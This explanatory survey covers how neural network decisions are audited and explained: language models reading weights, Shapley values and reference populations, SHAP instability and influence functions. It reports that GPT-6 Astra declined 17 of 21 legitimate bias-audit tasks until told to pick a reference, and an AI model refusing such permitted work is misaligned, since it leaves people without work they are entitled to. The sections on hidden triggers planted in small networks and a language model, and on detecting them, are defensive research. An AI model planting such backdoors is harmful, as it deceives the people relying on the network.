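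To find out why most tools failed, the team analysed the scores the tools gave to each field. After controlling for the field's identity and value, whether a field belonged to the rule explained about 56% of the variation in the scores from relevance patching, but about 2% for the logit lens. The field's identity alone explained 47% of the variation in the logit lens scores. The logit lens mostly showed that the model had represented a field, which the model does whether or not it uses that field to decide.

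Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any white-box tool can add:

best accuracy with the tool − best accuracy without it ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

X is a new record, Y is the network's decision on it and W is the tool's output. D stands for the answers already collected and V for the network's own explanation. I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. If the new record has already been queried, Y is known and the gain is 0. The gain is also 0 for every record if D covers all possible inputs, or if V is a true and complete statement of the network's rule. The limit applies to the best possible predictor. A weaker predictor can gain more, because the tool may help it use information it already had.

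Gemma-2-2B is small, the records listed their fields by name, and GPT-5.1 could not choose which records to query. The team considers the experiment an easy test that most tools still failed. But letting GPT-5.1 choose the queries might have helped the black-box side too.

### Reading weights as text

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT published a blog post on what they called weight-space programming. They had given GPT-6 Astra, a large OpenAI language model, the weights of small networks printed as rows of numbers. According to the summary in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026), Astra named the games that four networks had learned to play and the shapes that three others drew. It also repaired a failing network that drove a simulated car and wrote new game-playing networks from the rules of the games. But in all four attempts, it failed to tell from weights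 alone which of two language models had learned to flatter its users.

Within days, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the core experiments in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both named the right game in all 12 runs. When the team shuffled the numbers within each matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so the answers depended on how the weights were arranged.

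The group then asked which weights the answers came from. Each game is played on a ten-by-ten grid, and the prompt stated which inputs stood for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. The weights for cells that an object never visits stay small during training, so the first layer roughly maps where objects appear. The critic Sean Goedecke had already shown that a few lines of code turn these weights into a heat map from which a person can recognise the games.

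Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own to separate this map from the rest of the network. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but it did not identify that the player whacks a mole by choosing the "do nothing" action. In another game, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship. Astra described the movement almost exactly but never identified that the ship fires the bullets, and it called the game "Frogger" each time.

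Kundu removed the map by training networks on the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory instead of a picture. Claude Opus 5.5 still named three of the four games, in 14 of 20 attempts, and it recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. But its answers about training data were mostly guesses. It said "English" in all 15 runs with small language models, although only one of the three had learned English and the other two had learned Python code and Japanese in Latin letters.

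#### Failures on image classifiers

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested the same Claude model, without tools or class names, on image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. For a classifier of CIFAR-10, a common set of small photographs in ten classes, Claude named the classes in the right order. Ahmed then changed the order of the output classes, which left the accuracy at 82%. Claude correctly found that four outputs formed a group (they were the four vehicle classes), but it still assumed the usual order and misidentified all nine class pairs it interpreted.

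Claude was 70% confident that a satellite image classifier with 99.57% accuracy was a classifier of animal photographs. It noticed a feature that responds to dark green and favours one output, which it labelled "frog", but the correct label was trees. Ahmed concludes that Claude does accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers and fills in the meaning from familiar datasets. Most of these tests were run only once, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

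The same pattern appears in claims about the middle layers. In a cat-and-dog classifier, Claude sampled 10 of 78 hidden units and reported that the evidence for one class decreased from the top of the picture to the bottom, which it took as a sign of heads and ears. But across all 78 units, the evidence peaked in the second of four rows.

#### Objections to the MIT claim

Matthew Honnibal, another critic, objected that the MIT post treated very different experiments as one ability. Goworek and colleagues report that only three of the experiments relied on raw weights alone, and that all those on language models also used Python. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, said Astra probably had these abilities only because it had trained on earlier experiments by people.

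A successful repair is also weak evidence that the model that made it understood the fault. The MIT group reported that Astra raised a small language model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1% by removing an internal direction that made it repeat itself. Kundu had Claude work on the same small model. Claude's edits left that direction alone and changed the output layer, partly by making the choice of words more random, and the score rose from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%.

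### Written and trained networks

The strongest result for weight reading comes from a network that was written rather than trained. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write it to play Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to return a ball. They then gave two language models the network's weights and the game's rules and source code. The models could analyse the weights with Python but were not allowed to run the network. Each model translated the network into a short program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

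The programs also show the same mechanism. Two units track the direction of the ball, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. The network does not use the position of the bricks. The program gives a complete, readable reason for any single move, such as "the ball will land to the left of the paddle."

This works because Astra first designed a strategy and then turned it into weights. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero, and many are in the hundreds, so the units in the second layer act as switches. By contrast, the comparison network was trained with standard reinforcement learning, which adjusts weights after wins and losses. Nearly all of its weights are nonzero, their median size is 0.08 and none reaches 9. The group decompiled only networks that language models had written, so the perfect match may not extend to trained ones.

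People can call one unit in the credit network "surplus" and the other "debt" because someone designed them to represent those quantities. A network that learned the same scores from past loans might spread both quantities over many units.

Written networks also do poorly on tasks that people can't reduce to rules. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits classified 49.6% of test images correctly on average. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit reached 82.0%, and a trained network of the same size reached 96.7%. The networks that make contested decisions about scans or photographs are trained, so the Breakout result is little evidence about them.

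### The same audit with and without the weights

The MIT experiments left open whether Astra's success came from seeing the weights or from being able to calculate. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested the two separately. They trained networks to predict death within a month after a bleed around the brain, using simulated patients with 20 characteristics. In some datasets but not others, they planted a relationship that no doctor would expect, such as a risk that rises once a certain laboratory value exceeds 6.

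Astra had to explain each network and write a simple formula that imitated it. It had either the weights in the prompt and no tools, a calculator that held the weights, or a calculator that returned only the network's predictions. Liu and Yang counted a planted relationship as recovered if it appeared in the formula with the right sign and at least half its true strength.

| Access | 353 weights | 3,457 weights | 38,401 weights |
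|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, no tools | 12 of 12 | 4 of 6 | not tested |
| Calculator with weights | 3 of 3 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Calculator with predictions only | not tested | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Across all network sizes, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs with a calculator, and it reported no false relationship in 21 runs on networks without one. Having the weights made no measurable difference, and formulas derived from predictions alone were as accurate as those derived from the weights.

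Without tools, Astra worked out the function from the weights rather than memorising a pattern of numbers. Liu and Yang reordered the hidden units in two small networks and reversed the signs of half of them, which changes the weights but not the outputs. Astra found the same relationships as before, with nearly the same strengths.

#### Finding a group that the network treats differently

Liu and Yang also trained a network on faulty labels. In the training data, they lowered the recorded risk of women farmers over 65, as would happen if families took dying patients home and the hospital never recorded the deaths. The network then gave these patients about a fifth of the odds of death that an unbiased network gave them. With a calculator, Astra found the group in all six runs, three with the weights and three with predictions only. The groups it described overlapped almost perfectly with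 the true one. In six runs on the unbiased network, it raised one false alarm.

A simple script that tried every combination of up to three characteristics, with an optional age limit, also found the group in under a second using only predictions, though it placed the age limit at 70 instead of 65. Liu and Yang wrote the script knowing what kind of group to look for, whereas Astra designed its own search.

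When Astra had no tools and was instructed only to "Answer the user's request", it declined 17 of 21 tasks that asked it to find or repair such a distortion. It argued, for example, that without a specified reference, no one can say whether a group's predicted risk is lower than its other characteristics imply. Liu and Yang accept the mathematics but think Astra was answering a different question. When they told it to choose a defensible reference, name it and continue, it declined none of 24 tasks.

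The objection still matters for explanations, because the same problem arises for applicant A: the reason for the refusal depends on whether A is compared with B or with C. In the successful audits, Astra supplied the reference itself. It fitted a model in which each characteristic adds separately to the risk, over an invented population with balanced characteristics, and looked for patients who departed from that model. The one false alarm concerned patients with an extreme laboratory value, for whom the network does combine characteristics differently. With a different reference, Astra might have flagged other groups.

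A faithful description of a network can also mislead readers about patients. In networks without a planted relationship, Astra listed three to eight "unexpected" relationships per run. The networks did contain these relationships, but they were small irregularities left over from training.

### Hidden triggers and healthy networks

Seeing the weights should help most with behaviour that queries are unlikely to reveal, like the bonus for debts between 73,000 and 74,000. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) planted flaws, including triggers of this kind, in small networks that decide whether a radiotherapy request needs a physicist's attention. The correct decisions follow four written rules. One type of flaw made the network ignore a rule, another shifted a threshold, and the trigger made it wrongly pass certain requests if the treated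 volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights without tools and found the flaw in all 15 networks with an ignored rule or a shifted threshold, but found the trigger in only one of three. With up to 150 test requests and no weights, it found the ignored rules and the shifted threshold in two to three minutes, while reading the weights could take 15 minutes or more. It again found one trigger of three this way, but in a different network. One simple statistic computed from the weights found the ignored rules and another found the shifted thresholds, but neither found the triggers. Nusrat and Nusrat had chosen both statistics knowing which types of flaw to look for. Running about 400,000 requests through every network and comparing the answers with the written rules exposed all the flaws in a total of 0.4 seconds. This requires rules that someone can write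 as code, which few applications of deep networks have.

Claude had more trouble confirming that a network was healthy. When Nusrat and Nusrat gave it five healthy networks, it cleared only two without being pressed for an answer. They consider this the most important result for clinics, since an audit that can't clear a sound model can't be used to approve one. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) reports a related weakness. Three Claude models scored about 0.5 out of 1, roughly what guessing would give, on tasks about whether a network lacks a skill or merely fails to show it. GPT-6.1-sol, another OpenAI model, averaged 0.93 on tasks about what small networks do.

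Someone reading a language model's weights can sometimes tell that something is wrong with the model, but not what. Goworek and colleagues trained a model of 190 million weights to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appears. Astra, reading the weights as plain text without running code, told this model apart from a clean one in all 10 runs. When the team added the behavior only through extra training at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, which is hard to distinguish from guessing, and it did not find the keyword in any run of either experiment.

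In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model specifically to read weights. They trained it on networks with harmless defects, then tested whether it could detect hidden triggers, which it had never seen. They measured success by the chance that a network with a trigger gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. Across four kinds of trigger, the model scored between 0.74 and 0.89. The best handmade statistic scored 0.93 on the kind it suited and 0.45 on the faintest. The networks had only about 2,000 weights. For the easiest kind of trigger, catching 94% of the affected networks meant wrongly flagging 20% of the clean ones.

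Neither testing a network nor inspecting its weights is guaranteed to reveal a hidden trigger. Kabra and colleagues cite work showing that cryptography can hide a trigger that no efficient test will set off. Nusrat and Nusrat cite proofs that someone can also hide triggers from any efficient inspection of the weights.

### What carries over to one record

These experiments mostly examine whole networks, but someone who contests a decision already has the input in question, which makes triggers easier to find. In the altered credit network, an applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 7.35 scores 4.65 and gets the loan. Moving the debt by 0.05 in either direction removes the bonus and lowers the score to about −5.3 or −5.4. A few queries around this record reveal that the bonus depends on a narrow range of debt, which random queries would probably have missed.

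For the other things a single decision depends on, having the weights mainly saves queries. Liu and Yang's networks took at most 20 inputs, so someone without the weights can test each input with at most 20 additional queries. The same test on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would take 150,528 queries, whereas someone with the weights can compute the gradient in a single backward pass. Liu and Yang suggest that the small number of inputs and the smoothness of their networks may have made the task easier, so the match between predictions and weights may not hold for images or text. Zhong and colleagues come closest to testing this for individual records, since their tools scored the fields of particular records. The scores computed from gradients did identify fields on which the decision depended.

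Explaining the internal steps behind one decision requires access to the weights, but these studies hardly test the explanations. Claude's reports on the radiotherapy networks named the units that carried each rule. Nusrat and Nusrat did not score those explanations or switch the units off to check them.

A language model that reads weights is also a poor tool for computing a single output. Ahmed proposes testing this directly by giving the model a network and one input and asking for the exact output, but did not run the test. Kabra and colleagues did something similar with their specially trained reader and tiny networks. When the reader had to process a whole block of a network in one step, its accuracy stayed at 45%, the same as a classifier that ignores the block's weights. It reached 99% when it handled only one multiplication by a weight matrix at a time and ordinary code did the rest,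 but ordinary code could have done the multiplications too, without error.

When Astra had no calculator and the network had 3,457 weights, Astra often gave up on describing the whole function. Instead, it computed the gradient for one imaginary patient, aged 60 with average laboratory values, and applied it to all patients. Liu and Yang found that the gradient was correct, but applying it to everyone produced up to seven nonexistent effects. The same calculation would have accurately explained how small changes affect the decision about that one patient.

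## The reference population and its statistics

Debt explained A's refusal in the comparison with B, and income explained it in the comparison with C. The weights don't determine which explanation to choose. Those comparisons were easy because A differed from each colleague in only one entry on the form. Most approved applicants differ from A in both income and debt, so explaining the gap in score requires dividing it between the two.

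### Dividing the gap

The usual way to divide it is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features. Take an approved applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 1, who scores 9, and turn this reference applicant into A one entry at a time:

- If income changes first, the score falls from 9 to 5, and the change in debt then takes it to −2. Income accounts for −4 and debt for −7.
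- If debt changes first, the score falls from 9 to 0, and the change in income then takes it to −2. Debt accounts for −9 and income for −2.

The two orders give different shares because the extra unit depends on both entries. The Shapley value of each entry is its average share over the two orders, which is −3 for income and −8 for debt. These add up to −11, the difference between A's score and the reference applicant's.

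We can instead compare A with an approved applicant who has an income of 8, a debt of 3 and the same score of 9. Changing income first takes the score to −1 and then −2, while changing debt first takes it to 6 and then −2. The shares are −9 for income and −2 for debt. The main reason for the refusal has switched from debt to income, although the network, A's form and the reference score have not changed.

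For any number of features d, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of features that do not include i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S change before i does. The value function v(S) is the average score when the features in S have the explained record's values and the other, "absent" features take theirs from the reference population. The reference population enters the formula only through v, which appears in every term.

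Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the gap has all four of these properties: the shares add up to the whole gap, a feature that never changes v gets 0, features that always change v equally get equal shares, and the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of the shares for each. Practitioners often cite this result as a reason to prefer the method. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that the result holds only after someone has fixed v. Researchers fill in absent features in many ways, with very different results, so Sundararajan and Najmi consider the uniqueness result meaningless as a defence of the method. They propose comparing the record with one explicitly named baseline record, as in the two calculations for A.

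#### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients changes all the features together, in a straight line from a reference record r to the explained record x, and adds up the gradient along the way:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − rⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (r + α(x − r)) dα

The reference determines both where the line starts and the factor that multiplies the average gradient. On the line from the applicant with income 5 and debt 1 to A, the surplus unit switches off after 80% of the distance. The gradient is 2 for income and −3 for debt before that point, and 0 and −1 after it. Income therefore gets −2 × (0.8 × 2) = −3.2 and debt gets 3 × (0.8 × −3 + 0.2 × −1) = −7.8. These shares also add up to −11.

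| Reference applicant | Score | Shapley: income | Shapley: debt | Integrated gradients: income | Integrated gradients: debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 5, debt 1 | 9 | −3 | −8 | −3.2 | −7.8 |
| Income 8, debt 3 | 9 | −9 | −2 | −8.3 | −2.7 |
| Income 0, debt 0 | 1 | +3 | −6 | 0 | −3 |

In the first two rows, the choice of applicant matters far more than the choice of method. In the last row, the methods also disagree. Software often defaults to a record of zeros, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. An applicant with no income and no debt is a strange standard for a lender, and with that reference, A's modest income has a Shapley value in A's favour. If the reference is a record of average values, every feature in which the explained person is average gets a share of 0, even if the model relies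 on it heavily.

Common baselines for images are a black picture or random noise. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) note in *FRInGe* that these can produce qualitatively different explanations. Their method uses no reference image. It changes the explained image step by step until the network gives every class about the same probability. They add that the target probabilities could instead favour a chosen alternative class, which would then serve as a foil in the calculation.

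Attributions computed along the straight line can also reflect behaviour that has little to do with the record. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) added a small bump to a function of two inputs and moved it in a circle, always far from the point being explained. When the bump crossed the line from the baseline to that point, the integrated gradients there changed substantially.

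#### The score or the decision

Even with a fixed reference, the shares depend on which output we explain. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that explaining a probability, its log odds or the final accept-or-reject decision of the same model can change the sign of a share and the most important feature. The same happens with A's shares. If we count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, comparing A with the applicant who earns 5 and owes 1 gives income and debt −0.5 each, because replacing only one of that applicant's entries with A's leaves the approval in place. Against the applicant who earns 8 and owes 3, income gets −1 and debt gets 0. An applicant who asks about a refusal is probably asking about the decision, but most software explains the score or the probability.

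### Filling in absent features

A lender would normally compare A with a population instead of one person. Removing a feature then means giving it values from that population, and there are several ways to do so. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, list the main ones:

| Version | Values given to the absent features | Information required |
|---|---|---|
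| Fixed baseline | Those of one chosen record | One record |
| Uniform | Random values within each feature's range | Smallest and largest value of each feature |
| Marginal | Taken together from one random real record | The rows |
| Product of marginals | Each feature's value from a different random record | Each feature's distribution, separately |
| Conditional | Typical of records that share the values of the features kept | The rows, or a model of how features depend on each other |
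| Filtered by outcome | From records that received a certain decision | The rows and their scores |

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions on five datasets and also tried the explanations out on fraud analysts. No version was best on every standard measure of explanation quality. The study used logistic regressions and ensembles of decision trees, so the ranking may differ for neural networks.

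*The Explanation Game* (2019) concludes that the person asking should choose references to match a contrastive question. For example, the references should be approved applicants for the question "Why was I refused when others were approved?" and all applicants for "Why is my score below average?"

#### True to the model or true to the data

The marginal and conditional versions differ most when features are correlated. In the earlier example, the monthly repayment is always one hundredth of the debt, and the network ignores it. Suppose everyone in the reference population earns 3. Half of them owe 1 and score 5, and half owe 4 and score −2, so the average score is 1.5 and A is 3.5 points below it.

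The marginal version changes repayment without changing debt. The score stays the same, so debt gets −3.5 and repayment gets 0. The conditional version uses the expected score of people with A's repayment. They all owe 4 and score −2, so repayment alone is as informative as debt alone, and each gets −1.75.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) regards the choice between the marginal and conditional versions as often the most consequential in the method, and summarises the arguments for each. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that the conditional version confuses association with causation, and recommended the marginal version, which they call interventional, for almost all uses. Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred the conditional version for risk management. They argued that the marginal version gives implausibly large shares to highly correlated features because it runs the model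 on combinations that never occur, such as a debt of 40,000 with a repayment of 100.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), whose title gave the dispute its name, concludes that neither version is right in general. The two versions answer different questions. The marginal version's 0 is faithful to the network, which does not use the repayment. The −1.75 correctly reflects that A's repayment predicts a refusal, but it would mislead an applicant looking for something to change.

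The objection about impossible records still matters for a network that uses both columns. The network was not trained to score a large debt with a tiny repayment, yet its outputs for such records become part of the explanation. Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, propose keeping the marginal version but allowing only combinations that the database permits. In their example, a model built from decision trees refuses a 35-year-old a loan. Standard software gave the largest share, +0.23, to the column "life stage", partly by scoring applicants who were 35 and also "older", although age determines life stage in that database. When they excluded such combinations, life stage got exactly 0 and age became the leading reason. They computed both results exactly, so sampling error does not explain the change. Life stage got 0 because it is redundant once age is known, which does not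 prove that the model ignores the column.

### Can statistics replace the rows?

Banks have good reasons not to release their customers' records for use as references, and even the shares can reveal those records. For reference applicants like the two who score 9, A's income share equals 7 minus twice the reference income, and the debt share equals three times the reference debt minus 11. If the bank released its weights and told A that the shares were −3 and −8, A could work out that the reference customer earns 50,000 and owes 10,000.

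Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, address this leak. They consider it crucial to draw the reference data from the same distribution as the training data, which often means using the training records themselves. Their algorithms add calibrated noise, so that each explanation would be almost equally likely if any one record were missing. Each explanation weakens the protection, so they also developed a way to derive later ones from those already released without further loss of privacy. It would be simpler to publish descriptive statistics once, if those were enough.

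#### When one-column statistics are enough

For a linear model, the reference population's means are enough to compute each feature's marginal share, which is the feature's weight times the difference between the record's value and the mean. In a network with ReLU units, the spread matters too, as Kumar and Chandran also found for the models they studied. Suppose everyone in the reference population earns 3 and the average debt is 3. A's debt share is −1 if everyone owes 3, but −3 if half owe 1 and half owe 5.

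The full distribution of every column is still not enough when the network combines columns. Consider two reference populations of two applicants each:

| Reference population | Average score | Income share | Debt share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 8, debt 1; income 2, debt 5 | 6 | −4.5 | −3.5 |
| Income 8, debt 5; income 2, debt 1 | 3 | −3 | −2 |

Both populations contain the incomes 2 and 8 and the debts 1 and 5, so every statistic of a single column, such as its mean or range, is the same in both. The shares differ because high earners owe little in one population and a lot in the other. Using the average record, with income 5 and debt 3, gives shares of −3 and −2 for both populations, which happen to match those of the second. Drawing the columns independently gives −3.75 and −2.75, which match neither.

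The formula identifies the missing piece. With marginal references, A's income share is

½ · [ avg f(3, D) − avg f(I, D) + f(3, 4) − avg f(I, 4) ]

where I and D are the incomes and debts in the population. The first average needs only the list of debts, and the last only the list of incomes. Only avg f(I, D), the population's average score, depends on who has which debt. A bank that published this one number along with the distribution of each column would therefore have released everything needed to compute A's shares.

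This doesn't scale to longer forms. With ten features there are 1,024 sets S. One-column distributions are enough for the 11 sets that leave at most one feature absent, and the average score gives one more. The other 1,012 averages depend on how two or more columns vary together. Correlations help only partly. The surplus unit, for example, depends on how many applicants have debts above their incomes and by how much, and a correlation does not determine either.

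#### The percentile tables of 1998

An early commercial method worked entirely from statistics. Titan (1998), in *Fast explanations of scored observations*, a patent for the company HNC Software, explained the scores of neural networks that detect credit card fraud or assess loans. It first prepares a table:

1. The network scores a set of past records, preferably more than 1,000.
2. For each input, a program sorts the records by that input's value and cuts them into at most 20 bins. Small bins are merged.
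3. The program stores the average score in each bin, and a person writes a reason for the bin, such as "The amount of the transaction is too high."

For a new record, the program looks up the bin that each input falls into. It then compares each bin's average score with the record's own score. The input with the closest average is the main reason, and the next closest are further reasons. Suppose past applicants with debts like A's scored −1.8 on average and those with incomes like A's scored 1.2. A's score of −2 is closer to −1.8, so the bank would cite debt.

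Titan was replacing a method that swapped each input in turn for its population average and scored the record again. With 100 inputs, this took 100 extra runs per transaction, too slow for a system that handles tens of thousands of transactions an hour. Titan also objected that the method assumes the network is effectively linear, and that scores for the altered records can be highly unreliable if they differ from the training records. This last objection is similar to the one Aas, Jullum and Løland later raised against marginal Shapley values.

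The average score in a bin is an estimate of the conditional v for a single feature, so the tables have the same weakness as that version. Repayment bins would have exactly the same averages as debt bins, so the program could cite a column that the network ignores. The closest-score rule would also give an input unrelated to the score as a leading reason for an applicant with an average score, because that input has roughly the overall average in every bin.

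Titan's patent has expired, and Google's record lists the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac as its current owner. Fair Isaac's later patent, *Fast automatic explanation of scored observations* (Fahner and Zoldi, 2021), keeps the look-up tables but removes connections from the network so that the score becomes a weighted sum of functions of one input each, or of a few related inputs. The tables then lose nothing, because no interactions remain that they could leave out. Fahner and Zoldi write that explaining an arbitrary nonlinear score is in general impossible without potentially crude approximations, and that their restrictions trade some predictive performance for explainability. The credit network would fail their strictest test, since its surplus unit combines income and debt.

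Murphy and Shrestha's method also uses one-column statistics by design. For tables, it first draws each feature independently from its own distribution, then gradually narrows the draws to the record's values. It can therefore run without the joint rows, but the explanation refers to a population in which income and debt are unrelated.

### One applicant, five runs, different reasons

An exact Shapley value for one of d features requires 2^(d−1) sets of the other features, each averaged over the whole reference population. The widely used software SHAP therefore usually samples the reference rows and, for records with many features, the sets as well. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much the reasons change when only the sample changes.

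The researchers used four public datasets. German Credit has 988 loan applicants with 16 features, Diabetes has 392 patients with 8, ACS Income has 45,960 people with 8, and Give Me Some Credit has 45,000 borrowers with 10. They trained five kinds of model on each dataset, including two kinds of neural network. They explained every test record five times, each time with a fresh sample of 100 reference rows, a size that SHAP's official tutorials commonly use. In a separate comparison, they retrained the model and kept the explanation settings fixed.

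In one German Credit case, a neural network estimated a 0.94 probability that the applicant was a bad risk. For the same model and applicant, one explanation run gave credit amount, existing credits and loan duration as the top three reasons, while another gave savings, checking account status and credit history. Across the five runs, no feature was in the top three more than three times, and "existing credits" ranked anywhere from 2nd to 11th.

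This was an extreme case. For the median German Credit applicant, three features appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs. But smaller changes were common. For the transformer, the more complex of the two networks, two runs gave different top-three features in 28% of comparisons on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes, 24% on ACS Income and 49% on Give Me Some Credit. On Give Me Some Credit, the leading reason varied across the five runs for 67.7% of borrowers.

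The shares barely changed in size, so a stability check based on size would have passed all of these explanations. But many features have nearly equal shares, so a small change is enough to reorder them. On Give Me Some Credit, several models even gave less stable rankings for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

Using more reference rows reduces these changes. With 1,600 rows instead of 100, the 49% fell to 19%, and on Diabetes the changes almost disappeared with all 313 training records. On German Credit, about 9–13% of comparisons still differed with the full training data, because the software tried only 1,024 of the 65,536 possible sets of features. More rows also take more computing time. Explaining each of the 9,000 test borrowers once took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per borrower. At that rate, using all 36,000 training rows would take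 about an hour per borrower.

One shortcut is to use the k-means algorithm to summarise the population as 100 typical records. Repeated runs then gave nearly identical results, but those results can be wrong for the population the bank had in mind. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those computed with the full training data in 78% to 90% of comparisons. For a decision tree, they differed in 89% of comparisons with the typical records and 6% with 100 random rows. Hwang and colleagues note that the summary is strictly a different reference population, with its own correct Shapley values.

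A bank could also fix the random sample once so that every rerun gives the same explanation, but the 100 customers chosen would be no more appropriate. Hwang and colleagues recommend explaining each record several times and reporting the range of the results. In the case above, the applicant would then have learned that no three reasons stood out.

### What shares cannot tell an applicant

Even if the bank settles on one reference and computes the shares exactly, A might misread them. A might conclude from the income share of −3 that a small raise would help, but the surplus unit is off, so the score would not change. A might also conclude from the income share of 0, computed with integrated gradients against an all-zero applicant, that income is irrelevant, but a raise of 20,000 would reverse the refusal.

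Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such misreadings are unavoidable for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. In a complete method, the shares add up to the difference between the record's output and the average reference output. If a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a linear method gives each feature the share it would get if its function were the whole model.

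Two small networks that use only debt show the problem. Both score the reference applicant, with a debt of 1, at 9, and A, with a debt of 4, at −2. In the first network, the score falls by 3.67 points for every 10,000 of debt. In the second, it falls by 4.8 points per 10,000 up to a debt of 3.5 and then rises by 2 points per 10,000. Any complete method gives debt a share of −11 in both networks, but if A paid off a small part of the debt, the score would rise in the first and fall in the second.

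The theorem makes this general. Someone sees the shares and has to decide between two ways the network might behave near the record, for example whether the output rises or falls with a feature. Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of recognising one behaviour, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of recognising the other. For every rule based on the shares alone,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

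A coin flip achieves equality. The proof rests on two assumptions:

- The record's feature can vary within some range, and the reference population includes values inside that range but outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the record with a simple function, made of two linear pieces, everywhere else.

ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption. The proof shows that, for any behaviour near the record and any number, some such network has exactly that behaviour and the feature's share equals that number. The proof obtains this share by adjusting the function far from the record, where the reference population lies.

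The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues first tested this on a family of simple curves with randomly chosen coefficients, where the sign of the share disagreed with the direction of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and changed features by up to 10% of their range. In almost all experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both for deciding whether to raise or lower a feature and for detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. On tabular data, the plain gradient and LIME, which fits a simple model near the record, sometimes did much better. On images, no method clearly beat guessing.

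The result limits what someone can infer from the shares, but a person with the weights or with query access has other options. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, they recommend stating the question precisely and running the network on many changed records. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the input, n random queries within a distance δ never raise a false alarm for one feature. They detect a change of at least ε in the output with probability

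1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a 5% change in the input and a 1% change in the output, five queries give a detection rate of about 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, the paper estimates roughly 20,000 queries for a rate above 90%. A's question is much easier, because A can find out whether a raise of 20,000 would be enough by submitting the form once more with an income of 5. A can't learn this from an income share of −3 or −9.

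## Tracing a decision to training examples

The weights show that the bank's network takes points off for debt, which it learned to do from past loans. Training-data attribution estimates how removing or reweighting particular training examples would change an output.

A model's trained weights alone don't show how removing a training example would change a prediction. For example, a model might store only the mean of its training targets and predict that number for every input. It would store 2 whether it trained on {1, 3} or on {2, 2}, but removing one example would change the prediction to 1 or 3 in the first case and leave it at 2 in the second.

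### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics that avoids retraining the model once for every removed example. Instead of removing an example z, they give it a small extra weight ε in training:

θ(ε) = the weights that minimise R(θ) + ε·L(z, θ)

L is the loss on one example and R is the average loss over all n examples. Setting ε to −1/n removes z completely. The gradient is 0 at the minimum, so

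∇R(θ(ε)) + ε·∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H·(dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹·∇L(z, θ)

This rate is the influence function. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of R, and it measures how strongly the training examples together constrain the weights. Multiplying the rate by −1/n gives an estimate of how the weights would change if the model were trained without z. Multiplying this estimate by the gradient of A's score with respect to the weights gives an estimate of the change in A's score.

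Training on {1, 3} with the loss ½(z − θ)² gives θ = 2. The gradient for the example 3 is 2 − 3 = −1 and H is 1, so the influence is +1. Removing the 3 corresponds to ε = −½, so the predicted change in θ is −½ × 1 = −0.5. Retraining on {1} gives θ = 1, a change of −1. The estimate is half the true change because θ(ε) = (2 + 3ε)/(1 + ε) is nonlinear, and the influence function approximates it by its tangent at ε = 0.

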